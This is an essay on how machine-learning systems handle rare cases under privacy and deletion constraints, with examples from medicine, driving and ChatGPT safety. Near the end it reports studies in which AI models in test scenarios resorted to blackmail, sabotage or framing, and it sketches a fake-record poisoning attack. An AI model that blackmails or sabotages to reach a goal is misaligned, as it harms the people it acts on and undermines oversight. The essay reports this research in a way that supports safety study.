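The Cancer AI Alliance is trying federated learning on a much larger scale, with rare cancers among its targets. It links four American cancer centres, and one of them, Dana-Farber, says the combined data cover over a million patients. Another member, Fred Hutch (2026), described eight pilot projects in March, when the centres were still testing the platform. A pool of a million patients would include about 20 cases of a condition that affects one person in 50,000. By the rough calculation above, that is more than enough for the sparse task but slightly too few for the Gaussian one, even at ε = 8.

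Twenty records from different hospitals may also be less useful than twenty from the same one. *Putting the I in AML*, a review of machine learning in leukaemia, points out that federated learning doesn't make data from different sites consistent. If one hospital codes the reaction as an allergy and another as liver failure, the model may not learn that they are the same reaction. The review also mentions competition between institutions and unsettled legal questions about sending model updates across borders.

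Federated learning isn't a substitute for differential privacy. The records stay at each hospital, but every participating hospital receives the shared model, including whatever it has memorized. A pool ten times larger will also include reactions ten times rarer, many of them with a single record. Pooling therefore leaves the conflict in place, but for rarer cases that affect fewer patients.

### Pretraining on public data

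Developers can also train a model on public data before fine-tuning it on private records with differential privacy, which greatly improves the accuracy of private image classifiers. Public data may contain examples of the rare case itself, such as published reports of the drug reaction, and can teach the model which features are generally informative. In the Gaussian task, the memorization needed is proportional to the number of measurements. A pretrained model that condensed 10,000 measurements into 100 informative ones could therefore reduce it a hundredfold, provided the cluster could still be distinguished.

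Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object that public data is often personal too. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early language model, on its users' messages with a very strict privacy guarantee (ε = 0.1). A user called Peter W. begins a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company has technically kept its promise, because the guarantee covers only the users' messages. The company is invented, but GPT-2 really had memorized the phone number of a real Peter W., who had once included it in a report to the government. GPT-2's training data also included a long transcript of a private online conversation whose participants probably didn't know anyone had published it.

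This objection is especially serious for rare cases. The best public account of a very rare reaction may be a forum post by someone who had it. A model that learned about the reaction from that post would still depend on one person's data, and that person would have no protection.

One reply is to pretrain only on carefully chosen sources, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have consented. For drug reactions, textbooks and safety notices might be enough. Tramèr and colleagues support this approach but leave open whether the resulting models would perform as well, because much of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from huge, unchecked datasets.

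They also doubt that public data covers the cases where privacy matters most. In a standard test of private learning, researchers pretrain a model on ImageNet and fine-tune it on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of photographs. Every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so the model has already learned to recognize cats and aeroplanes before the private training starts. Medical images are less common online, and BASIC-L, a large image model trained on web data, scored only 59.6% on a two-way cancer-detection test where guessing scores about 50%.

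That result is several years old and involved no fine-tuning. In later work that Tramèr and colleagues discuss, models pretrained on public images and then privately fine-tuned on chest X-rays came close to the best non-private results. The researchers who trained them didn't also train a private model from scratch, so it's uncertain how much the pretraining helped. A good average on chest X-rays also doesn't show whether the models recognize the rarest findings.

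### Simulated and synthetic cases

Collecting more real examples of dangerous situations can mean waiting for more people to be hurt. Simulation avoids this, and simulated patients have no privacy to protect.

Rare genetic diseases provide some of the best evidence that simulated cases can help with real ones. *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions* describes 42,680 artificial patients, 20 for each of 2,134 disorders. They have about 22 recorded symptoms and 14 candidate genes each, compared with 24 symptoms and 13 genes for real patients with the same diseases. Similar counts would be weak evidence by themselves, because a simulated patient could have the right number of symptoms in an impossible combination.

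Diagnosing real patients is a stronger test of a model trained on simulated ones. Zitnik Lab's *Few shot learning for rare disease diagnosis* (2025) presents SHEPHERD, which learns from simulated patients and a database of known links between genes, symptoms and diseases. The test group was 465 real patients with 299 diseases, most of which affected only one patient in the group. Given a shortlist averaging 13 genes, SHEPHERD ranked the correct gene first for 40% of patients.

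Training for that task also used about 1,600 real patients, so the result can't be attributed to simulation alone. For another task, SHEPHERD was trained only on simulated patients, then searched a separate group of real patients for someone with the same faulty gene as a given patient. It ranked a match first in 11.5% of searches, which is far from reliable but better than an existing method that compares lists of symptoms.

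These simulations draw on published medical knowledge. If the literature already describes the dangerous reaction, the hospital can simulate it and may lose little by deleting the patient's record. But if she is the first known case, the simulations won't include her reaction.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, can simulate a tornado, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The simulator is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo says this prepares its cars for rare events, but the announcement gives no figures for how much simulated practice improves driving on real roads.

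A real test came on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems and temporarily restricted where and when its cars could drive if flooding was likely.

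The recall report doesn't mention simulation, so we can't tell from this incident whether simulated training failed or had never covered such a road. The incident does show that being able to simulate floods doesn't guarantee a car will handle one safely. The car detected the water but responded wrongly, and more examples of what floods look like might not have corrected that.

Hospitals can also make synthetic records by training a generator on their own patients, but this is a much weaker source of extra examples because the data processing inequality applies to the generator too. If a hospital has one patient with the reaction and generates a thousand variations of her record from its own data alone, n is still 1. A model trained on those variations can't hold more information about the reaction than the original record contained, and in the Gaussian task an accurate model must still hold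 thousands of bits about her. Training the generator with differential privacy would protect her, but both the guarantee and the loss of accuracy on singletons would carry over to every model trained on its output.

Synthetic variations may still improve accuracy by helping training make better use of the information it has, as rotated copies of a photograph do. They can also contain new information if the generator draws on knowledge missing from the hospital's records. A generator that had learned how related drugs affect the body could produce synthetic patients who differ from the original in realistic ways, and the limit for a single record would no longer apply. Whether that protects privacy overall depends on where the extra knowledge came from. If it came from other people's medical histories, Tramèr and colleagues' objection to public pretraining data applies here too.

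## The view that memorized material can be stored where it can be deleted

Even in a large pool of records, some reactions appear in only one patient. Another view is that a system has to remember such patients but should store their records outside the model's shared weights, where information from many people is mixed together. If each record is stored separately, the hospital can use it for as long as it is allowed to and delete it on request.

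This view is compatible with the theorems on memorization. The bounds proved by Feldman and by Brown and colleagues apply to everything a learning algorithm produces, so a database that the model consults counts as part of the model. Moving a patient's record into a database makes it easier to find and erase, but the whole system still has to hold as much information.

### Looking facts up in a database

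Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters only on text with little legal risk, such as out-of-copyright books and openly licensed code. They put riskier text, including news, emails and clinical notes, in a datastore that the model consults as it writes. For every token in that text, the datastore holds the token itself and a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the words before it. The system predicts the next token in four steps:

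1. It turns the text so far into a vector.
2. It finds the stored vectors closest to that one.
3. It checks which tokens followed them, giving more weight to closer matches.
4. It blends the result with the model's own prediction, in fixed proportions.

Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On clinical notes, the datastore cut perplexity from 19.0 to 6.6, while Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text, scored 13.1. Over eight kinds of text, the datastore cut the average from 19.0 to 12.0, close to Pythia's 11.3. These tests favored the datastore approach because each kind of text had its own datastore, so the system searched only clinical notes when it predicted clinical notes.

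"SILO Language Models" tested deletion by having its system predict each Harry Potter book, first with the other six in the datastore and then with none of them. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model with no datastore. The model was never trained on the books, so deleting their entries from the datastore is exact unlearning.

SILO searches its datastore at every token. The models in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) instead learn to look up only specific facts, such as a date of birth. A separate model marks these facts in the training text and copies them into a database. The marked words don't count towards the model's score during training, so training does little to make it memorize them, and it learns to write a query instead.

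In a deletion test, researchers erased the database entries for 5% of 200 invented authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen the deleted authors, and performance on everything else held up.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with a vector taken directly from the model's internal state. (Yair Feldman is not the Feldman of the long-tail theorem.) The table gives scores out of 100 for the paper's 360-million-parameter models, trained on Wikipedia.

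| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (questions about obscure people and things) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (share of facts in a biography that are correct) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

The database helps most with obscure facts, which supports the idea that rare knowledge doesn't have to be stored in the weights. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in their models' weights. With the database off, the model still completes more than a quarter of the T-REx statements, by recall or good guessing, and its biographies are more accurate than the ordinary model's, though perhaps only because they are vaguer.

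### A deletion request in a retrieval system

Suppose the hospital's system works by retrieval, and the patient with the rare reaction asks for deletion.

1. The hospital finds every entry that came from her record. Co-LMLM makes this fairly easy, because it links each entry to a source document.
2. It erases those entries and their vectors, along with any backups.
3. It looks for copies from other sources, such as a letter in which another doctor describes her case.
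4. It checks whether the weights ever trained on her record. In a system like SILO they didn't, so the job is done. Zhao and colleagues' method hides only the marked facts and trains on the rest of the document, so traces may remain.

The hospital has avoided retraining, and warnings for patients with other reactions haven't changed. But the chance of a correct warning for the next patient with her reaction falls as much as it would have after retraining.

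A database lets the hospital separate the medical fact from the person. The hospital can erase the patient's record and keep an entry, taken from a textbook, saying that the drug can cause the reaction. But if hers is the only known case, that entry exists only because of her record, and exact unlearning would remove it too.

### Training on shards

A system can also divide its training data so that each record affects only one part of the model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known method, SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by voting or averaging. Within each shard, training adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies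 the method to deleting whole classes.

The hospital splits its 50,000 records into 20 shards of 2,500, and each shard into 50 slices of 50. Suppose the patient's record is in slice 30 of shard 7. To delete it, the hospital loads the copy of that shard's model saved before slice 30 was added, then repeats the training from there without her record. The other 19 models were not trained on it and don't change. Later slices take longer because the model trains on all the earlier ones again, so the deletion repeats about 66% of the training work for that shard, or 3.3% for the whole system. The deletion is exact because none of the resulting models has been trained on her record.

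Sharding saves less time as deletion requests accumulate. If 60 requests arrive together, they will probably affect 19 of the 20 shards, and retraining those would take the hospital almost as long as retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard.

The cost in accuracy depends on how many examples of each class a shard contains. They used 20 shards for three data sets:

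- On shopping records, with about 6,250 examples per class in each shard, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.
- On photographs of house numbers, with about 3,000, it also fell by less than 2 points.
- On ImageNet, with about 64, the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 points.

Starting from a model pretrained on public images reduces the loss. In a test with 10 shards and 100 classes, the same measure fell by less than 1 point.

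These are averages over all classes, and a rough calculation suggests that singletons do much worse. Only one of the hospital's 20 models was trained on the record of the patient who had the rare reaction. Suppose that model gives the next patient an 80% chance of having the reaction, and the other 19 give 10%. The average is 13.5%, compared with 10% if the first patient's record had never been in the training data. Sharding has cut her record's influence on the prediction from 70 percentage points to 3.5, even before she asks for it to be deleted. In a majority vote, the other 19 models would outvote the one trained on her record. The hospital could issue a warning whenever any one model predicts the reaction, but then it would get the false alarms of all 20.

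Sharding also undoes some of the benefit of pooling. If 20 patients have the reaction and each is in a different shard, each model is trained on only one case. In the Gaussian task that Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu studied, one model trained on all 20 patients needs to hold about d/20 bits about them. Twenty separate models, if each is to be accurate, need about d bits each, which is 400 times as much in total.

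The hospital could put similar patients in the same shard, but if every model's vote counted equally, the others would still outvote the one model that had learned the reaction. The system would need a way to decide which model to rely on.

### Modules that can be switched off

In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each data owner trains an extra module on its own data, and removing that module removes all influence of the data. Every owner starts with the same public model, which stays frozen so that modules trained separately will work together. A router chooses which modules process each token, according to how closely the text resembles each owner's data.

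The full version has a public module and seven others, for subjects such as news, code and mathematics. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Keeping the data separate lowered performance modestly in a smaller version with four modules, which scored 47.8, against 51.5 for a model trained on all the same data at once with twice the computing power. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed.

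Giving each hospital its own module suits a hospital that wants to withdraw from a shared project. It helps a single patient less, because her hospital must retrain its whole module to remove her record. The router may also miss rare cases, because it starts from the average of an owner's documents, and an unusual patient's record may not be close to her hospital's average.

### Steering memorization into removable neurons

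Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, try to isolate memorized material within a single model. Most neurons in the layers they modify are active for every text. Each text also activates a small subset of the remaining neurons, and that subset is the same every time the text appears.

The method relies on forgetting. When a text recurs in training, the shared neurons learn some of its exact wording, then partly lose it as they train on other texts. The pool neurons assigned to that text are active less often, so they retain the wording better. Once they hold it, training does little to teach it to the shared neurons again. Patterns common to many texts still build up in the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues argue that this method works better than removing memorization from a finished model, because ordinary training entangles memorization with general ability.

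In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the pool removed at least half of the gap between performance on repeated stories and on new ones. The models remained about as good at new stories as ordinary models. But the researchers switched off the whole pool in every test. A hospital that did the same would lose whatever the model had learned from only one patient, even if that patient had not asked for deletion.

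Their next design, described in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), makes the memories usable. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. When an article's neurons are on, the model recalls facts that appear only in that article. Turning them off removes those facts but keeps the ones that other articles share or imply, so the model behaves much like one retrained without the article.

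The separation also resisted an attack. In a second experiment, the team treated the Harry Potter books as one source, switched off its neurons, and then trained the model on part of the books to see whether the rest would come back. The model relearned no faster than one that had never seen the books, whereas the same attack reversed a standard unlearning method within 10 training steps.

These experiments only switched neurons off, which does not erase them. Anyone with the weights, the code and an article's title could turn its neurons back on, because the title determines which neurons the article uses. The hospital could permanently set those neurons to zero, but about 75,000 other articles also use each one. Erasing one article would on average remove 1 in 80 of every other article's neurons, and erasing 55 would remove about half.

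Developers also have to define the sources before training. If they define each document as a source and a patient appears in eight, fulfilling her deletion request means finding all eight documents and removing the neurons selected for each.

### Recognizing which record applies

A stored record helps the next patient only if the system links it to the new patient's case. The tests of natively unlearnable models don't cover this step, because the researchers themselves switched on the neurons for the correct article.

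Co-LMLM has to find the right entry unaided. Its best version answered 50.6% of PopQA questions correctly. Yair Feldman and colleagues traced most of its errors to fetching the wrong entry and a smaller number to not looking anything up. The model rarely misused the right fact once it had retrieved it. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points. The hospital's problem is probably harder, because a PopQA question names the person or thing it asks about, while the next patient arrives with symptoms and no diagnosis.

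Recognition can also depend on the personal details that a hospital would most like to discard. In Brown and colleagues' diagnosis task, two patients with the same reaction share 170 of 1,000 features and agree on about half of the others by chance, for a total of about 585. Unrelated patients agree on about 500. If the hospital keeps the first patient's full record, almost none of 50,000 unrelated patients would match a new patient with the same reaction as well as the first patient does. But if it keeps only 200 random features, the two agree on about 117, and around 500 of the unrelated patients would match at least as well. Doctors who know which features matter could keep just those, but they may not know which ones matter when they have seen only the first case.

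### Keeping a record confidential

Deletion and confidentiality are separate guarantees. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that differential privacy doesn't amount to deletion, because any ε above zero lets a record leave some trace. Likewise, a system that can delete a record may still reveal it before the deletion.

Retrieval systems are especially vulnerable to privacy leaks because they work by copying. Co-LMLM, for example, inserts the stored words directly into its answer. Someone who knows part of the patient's history could type it in and get the rest from the system, and the more closely the query matches her record, the more reliably the search will find it. Min and colleagues say that SILO doesn't prevent copying from its datastore.

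Separate modules also leak training data, though Shi and colleagues found a low rate. They gave models the opening of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried ten times to get the rest. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from the model trained on them and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with that module included. A public model that had never seen the documents produced 0.1%, presumably because some continuations are predictable. These averages don't show whether unusual documents are more at risk. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the module with differential privacy, which again reduces accuracy on singletons.

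A database offers protections that model weights don't. A hospital can log every use of a patient's record, restrict access to certain doctors, and show them a warning without the text behind it. These controls reduce the risk, but the warning still reveals something about the patient.

Differential privacy can limit what answers reveal. When a model is trained privately, the privacy loss is fixed at training, and the guarantee covers every answer the model gives. With a private datastore, the loss grows each time an answer draws on the record. In the running example, her record raises the next patient's chance of a warning from 10% to 80%. That eightfold increase requires an ε of at least 2.1 (the natural logarithm of 8) for one answer. In the worst case these losses add up, so the fourth such answer takes the total past 8. With an ε of 0.1 per answer, the hospital could give 80 answers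 for the same total, but her record could then raise the chance of a warning only from 10% to about 11%. Counting privacy loss against a record only when the system uses it would make the privacy budget last longer for rare cases, which seldom come up. But it wouldn't relax the limit on any single answer, including the only one the next patient gets.

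## Whether an argument about average accuracy applies to rare emergencies

For the hospital, missing one life-threatening reaction is far worse than misreading a hundred harmless rashes. Feldman's theorem and the results that build on it count every error equally. Weighting errors by harm strengthens the case for memorization in some emergencies and almost removes it in others.

### Weighing errors by harm

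The calculation below is a rough extension of Feldman's setting, not a published result. Take a kind of case that makes up a share α of all cases, and let s be the harm that one error on it does. A model trained on n examples can memorize that kind of case only if at least one example is in the data, which has probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If seeing an example raises accuracy by Δ, the harm that memorization can be expected to prevent, per future case, is

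expected benefit = s × α × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) × Δ

Suppose the patient's reaction affects one person in 50,000, the hospital has 50,000 records, and Δ is 0.70, as in the earlier example. About 20 of the next million patients will have the reaction. The records have a 63% chance of including an example, so memorization prevents about 9 missed reactions on average. If the reaction were a hundred times rarer, that chance would fall to 1%, and memorization would prevent about 0.0014 missed reactions on average.

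| Frequency of the reaction | Chance that 50,000 records include it | Harm per error needed to match the one-in-50,000 case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | over 99.9% | 0.06 times as much |
| 1 in 50,000 | 63% | the same |
| 1 in 500,000 | 9.5% | 66 times as much |
| 1 in 5 million | 1% | 6,400 times as much |

Below a frequency of 1/n, the benefit falls roughly with the square of the frequency, because rarity reduces both the chance of having an example and the number of patients it could help. Very rare emergencies can still add up. A hundred different reactions that each affect one patient in 5 million are together as common as the original patient's reaction, but the records will include only about one of the hundred. Nearly all the future patients in this group will have a reaction that is not in the records, so memorization will not help them.

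Once the hospital has a record of the reaction, the chance of having seen it is 1, and the benefit of remembering it is s × α × Δ. The hospital doesn't know α, but in the Zipf example the average α for a singleton, Feldman's τ₁, is about 0.47/n. At that rate, about 9 of the next million patients will belong to the same subpopulation, and remembering the record will catch six or seven of them who would otherwise be missed. This assumes that dangerous kinds of case are as common as harmless ones. If regulators withdraw drugs that often cause grave reactions, the remaining dangerous singletons will tend to be rarer.

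Harm also affects which singletons are worth memorizing. Suppose 85 of the 8,500 singletons in the Zipf example are dangerous, and an error on one of those kinds does 1,000 times as much harm as any other error. A model that fails to fit those 85 loses only 0.08 percentage points of average accuracy, which would probably go unnoticed in an ordinary test. Yet those errors account for 91% of the harm from failing to fit all 8,500. The hospital could therefore avoid most of the harm while strictly protecting the other 8,415 patients, but the full loss of privacy would fall on 85 people with unusual and serious illnesses.

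### Principles in place of examples

If an emergency has never been recorded, a system has to handle it by some means more general than memorization. One proposal is to teach models principles and the reasons behind them instead of relying on examples of correct behavior.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the two approaches in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed models in fictional situations where they could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

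The researchers got the same result with 1/28 as much data by training on quite different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial, since the rate was 19% when they skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. AI models generated this training data, so the improvement didn't depend on memorizing anyone's private records.

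Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* why examples alone can be a poor guide. They trained two copies of a model on the same statements about which cheeses it prefers. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. The first then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The hospital has a similar problem with its one patient, because her record doesn't show which of her features explain the reaction.

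In a version of the blackmail test, they found that explanatory documents followed by examples cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Examples with written-out reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. But with up to 80,000 examples, the second model did about as well without the documents. Enough examples can apparently make up for missing explanations, but rare emergencies provide very few.

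A model can also learn to apply principles that it is given only during use. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to do this without human-labelled data. In 67–87% of comparisons on principles absent from training, the trained models' answers beat those of models that were only prompted to reflect. The gains extended to medical and financial principles.

These experiments test whether a model behaves well when it already has the relevant facts. Claude can recognize blackmail without a rare training example, but the hospital's model needs some source for the fact that a particular drug causes a particular reaction, because it can't derive that from a principle. Following a principle such as "stop a new drug if the patient suddenly gets worse" could still save the patient even if the model can't identify the reaction. Principles are therefore most useful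 for choosing a response, and examples for recognizing what is happening. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and mostly small and mid-sized models.

### Combining memorized parts

There is a reply on behalf of memorization. An emergency may be new only as a combination, and a model that has memorized its parts might be able to put them together. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove that this works in a simple setting. Each example contains a few features, some common and some rare, and the outcome is a weighted sum of those features plus random noise. The model learns as follows:

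1. Many examples contain only common features, and these determine the common features' weights.
2. Most of the others contain exactly one rare feature. Subtracting the known effects of the common features leaves the effect of the rare one.
3. Because the outcome is a sum, the model can add the effects of rare features that it has never seen together.

If a new case combines t rare features that each appeared once in training, the expected squared error is at most about σ²t, where σ is the size of the noise. This bound ignores a logarithmic factor and a small error on the rest of the case. Without noise, the model recovers almost every rare feature in the data exactly.

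In the hospital example, suppose a rare gene variant and a rarely used drug each occur in one patient in 50,000, independently of each other. Only one patient in 2.5 billion has both, so the chance that the hospital's records include such a patient is 0.002%. But the chance that the records include the variant and the drug separately is 40%. A hospital with 1,000 rare features on record could in principle handle 499,500 pairs of them. This also makes forgetting more harmful, because deleting the only record of one feature affects 999 pairs.

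Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks trained to add the values of three images. The training data included ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Each character had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared in only one training example. The researchers then tested the networks on pairs of these characters that had never appeared together. Networks that processed the three images separately before combining them had test losses of 0.14 to 0.18. Penalizing large weights to discourage memorization raised these losses to between 0.64 and 2.87, although the training loss stayed below 0.06. A network that processed all three images together had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so memorization helped only when the network's design allowed it to combine what it had memorized.

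Because the Omniglot test reused the exact images from training, it shows only that a network can recombine memorized parts. With the next patient, the network would also have to recognize a new instance of a part it has seen once. An earlier test used new images of a rare digit, but the network had generally seen that digit more than once.

The theory also assumes that effects add up. Two drugs can each be harmless alone but dangerous together, and a model that adds their separate effects will classify the combination as safe. The guarantees require the frequencies of rare features to fall faster than under Zipf's law, which Feldman uses in his example. Errors were higher in simulations where frequencies followed Zipf's law.

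### Wrong and planted records

When a record is the only one of its kind, no similar records can correct its errors. In Zhou and colleagues' theorem, the error on a rare feature shrinks as more examples of it appear, so what is learned about a feature seen once carries all the noise in that example. They acknowledge that memorization can be harmful when rare features are mislabelled or the correlations between them are misleading. The memorized mistake would then carry over to every combination that includes the feature.

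A sensible policy would let a single record trigger a warning but never cancel one, because the acceptable chance of error depends on what the record makes the model do. Suppose missing a dangerous reaction is 100 times as bad as giving a needless warning. If a record leads the model to warn similar patients, it is worth remembering unless there is more than a 99% chance that it is wrong. If it leads the model to withhold a warning, the hospital should trust it only if that chance is below 1%.

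The same policy would weaken a deliberate attack. Someone who wanted to hide a drug's dangers could submit a fake record of a patient who had all the early signs but recovered without trouble. If real examples are scarce, one such record might be enough. Differential privacy limits this attack for the same reason it limits learning from the real patient. At ε = 1, one fake record can make any answer at most about 2.7 times as likely (ignoring δ), but ten can make it up to about 22,000 times as likely.

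### Driving

In driving, the useful part of a rare example is usually impersonal. A car can learn from a flooded road or a broken traffic light without memorizing who was nearby. Privacy is therefore a smaller obstacle than in medicine, and the main dispute is whether examples, reasoning or human help works best.

*Alpamayo-R1*, a 2025 paper on a driving model, describes systems trained to imitate human drivers as brittle in rare, dangerous situations, and proposes reasoning as a remedy. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested this approach on 1,000 unusual scenes, such as accidents, road closures and bad weather. Three of the four reasoning models planned paths averaging 2.5 to 3.7 metres from the reference path, compared with 10 to 18 metres for models that don't reason. The fourth reasoning model averaged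 22 metres.

It isn't clear that reasoning caused the improvement. Across ten reasoning models, at least one planned action contradicted the written reasoning in 50–97% of scenes. The reasoning was usually right when the two disagreed, so a model could write that the car should slow down for a closed lane and then plan to keep its speed. Turning the reasoning into nonsense had only a weak effect on the planned path. Some of the better models' advantage may come from other differences, such as their training data.

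Cars can also stop and ask a person for help. This works well when they need help at different times, but many emergencies affect a whole city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

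In an invented example, 1,500 cars each need two minutes of human help once a day. If the requests come at random times, about two people are busy at any moment. If they all come at once, 50 hours of work arrives immediately. The average error rate could be the same on both days. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Part of Waymo's planned fix was to rely less on people by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively.

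A clear rule isn't always enough either. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its warning lights flashing, but by December 2025, officials there had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that school year. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the cars could slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software in November, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, and Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes another in January.

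Waymo also looked for more examples. It met with the district in December to review data on different light patterns and conditions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). None of this required personal data, and Waymo could collect as many examples as it needed by filming parked buses.

### Rare disease

The argument for memorization applies much better to rare diseases. A model often can't work out the link between symptoms and a disease from general principles, and each disease may have only a few known patients. The useful data are also medical records, in which an unusual diagnosis may be enough to identify someone.

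Human help is easier to arrange in medicine than on the road, because a doctor is already involved and pausing rarely obstructs anyone else. But the doctor may never have seen the disease either, so the model may have to refer the case to a specialist. It also has to detect that the case is unusual, because it won't flag a dangerous reaction for review if it confidently misclassifies it as a common rash.

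The hospital could make the model more cautious, but this produces false alarms. Suppose the model is right about 99% of patients with the reaction and 99% of those without it. In a million patients, it will flag about 20 who have the reaction and 10,000 who don't, so doctors must check roughly 500 patients for each real case. If remembering the first patient's record cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, they would check only about 50. The hospital can therefore replace some memorization with doctors' time, which is worthwhile if missing one reaction is worse than making 500 checks. This works only if the model can detect some sign of danger without the record.

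### Chatbot users at risk of suicide

Conversations about suicide are a small share of chatbot use, but they are numerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of users above 900 million in February, which would mean about 1.35 million people a week if the share hadn't changed.

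In the harm-weighted formula, such a case is nearly certain to appear in training data. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of a million messages would include about 500. A model can learn the common patterns from many people without depending on any one of them, and even fairly strict differential privacy might allow this. The difficulty returns for the long tail of people within this group who express themselves in unusual ways, through private jokes, local slang or hints spread over several weeks.

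OpenAI combines principles with examples: it wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, and clinicians wrote model answers. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that met its standards rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the 9% that still fell short isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The right answer can be uncertain. Clinicians who rated responses in this and related areas agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which is a good reason not to let a model rely on a single labelled example.

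OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about a user's earlier warning signs that help ChatGPT recognize danger across several conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes outside the model for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern. Safe responses improved by 39% in tests of suicide and self-harm cases that ran across conversations. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain errors. Each note helps with a later crisis involving the same user, so the model doesn't need to memorize one user's words to help another.

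OpenAI also refers some cases to people. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that adults can name someone for the company to alert if they seem to be at serious risk. Automated systems flag the conversation, and a small trained team reviews it, ideally within an hour. The alert leaves out what the user said, but the reviewers still have to examine the user's situation, so human help also reduces the user's privacy.

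The number of cases is also a problem. Spending ten minutes on each of 1.35 million people would take 225,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of about 5,600 reviewers. Automated systems therefore have to select the few cases that a person sees, and any they miss get no review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. A similar system alerts parents of teenagers, but Chakarian's (2026) *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* covers a report that it had failed to do so.

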